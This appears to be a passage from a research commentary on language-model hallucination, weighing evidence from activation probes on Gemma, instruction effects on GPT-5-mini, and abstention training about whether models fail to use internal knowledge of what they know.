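The experiment offers some evidence that Gemma has information it does not use well. The researchers sampled up to 256 corrections or retractions from the original model for each flagged claim. When probes reading Gemma's internal activity chose among them, the success rate rose from 17% with one sample to 34% with 256. When Gemma's written ratings from 1 to 10 were used to choose instead, the rate reached only 22%.

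However, the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples, while Gemma had only an instruction. Its ratings may have been poor because it had no examples of what Gemini would accept. The same problem affects the policy that Nguyen and colleagues trained to decide when a model should abstain.

An inserted correction can stop a model from building on an earlier mistake, but it may also act as an instruction to be careful. Kalai and colleagues changed GPT-5-mini's error rate several-fold with an instruction alone, so a large effect does not require repairing a faulty signal. Attaching similar corrections to randomly chosen claims would show how much of the reduction depends on the probes finding the right claims.

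The abstention training by Yang and colleagues is more informative about self-assessment. Before this training, their model gave false answers to 74% of unknown questions, even though one layer could learn from a few hundred examples to separate them from known questions fairly well. Failed self-assessment is therefore unlikely to explain most of these errors. They could come from a control failure or from training that rewards guessing, which is the cause Yang and colleagues favour, but the result does not show which. Ordinary finetuning produced nearly the same improvement, so the method could succeed even if the signal was not at fault.
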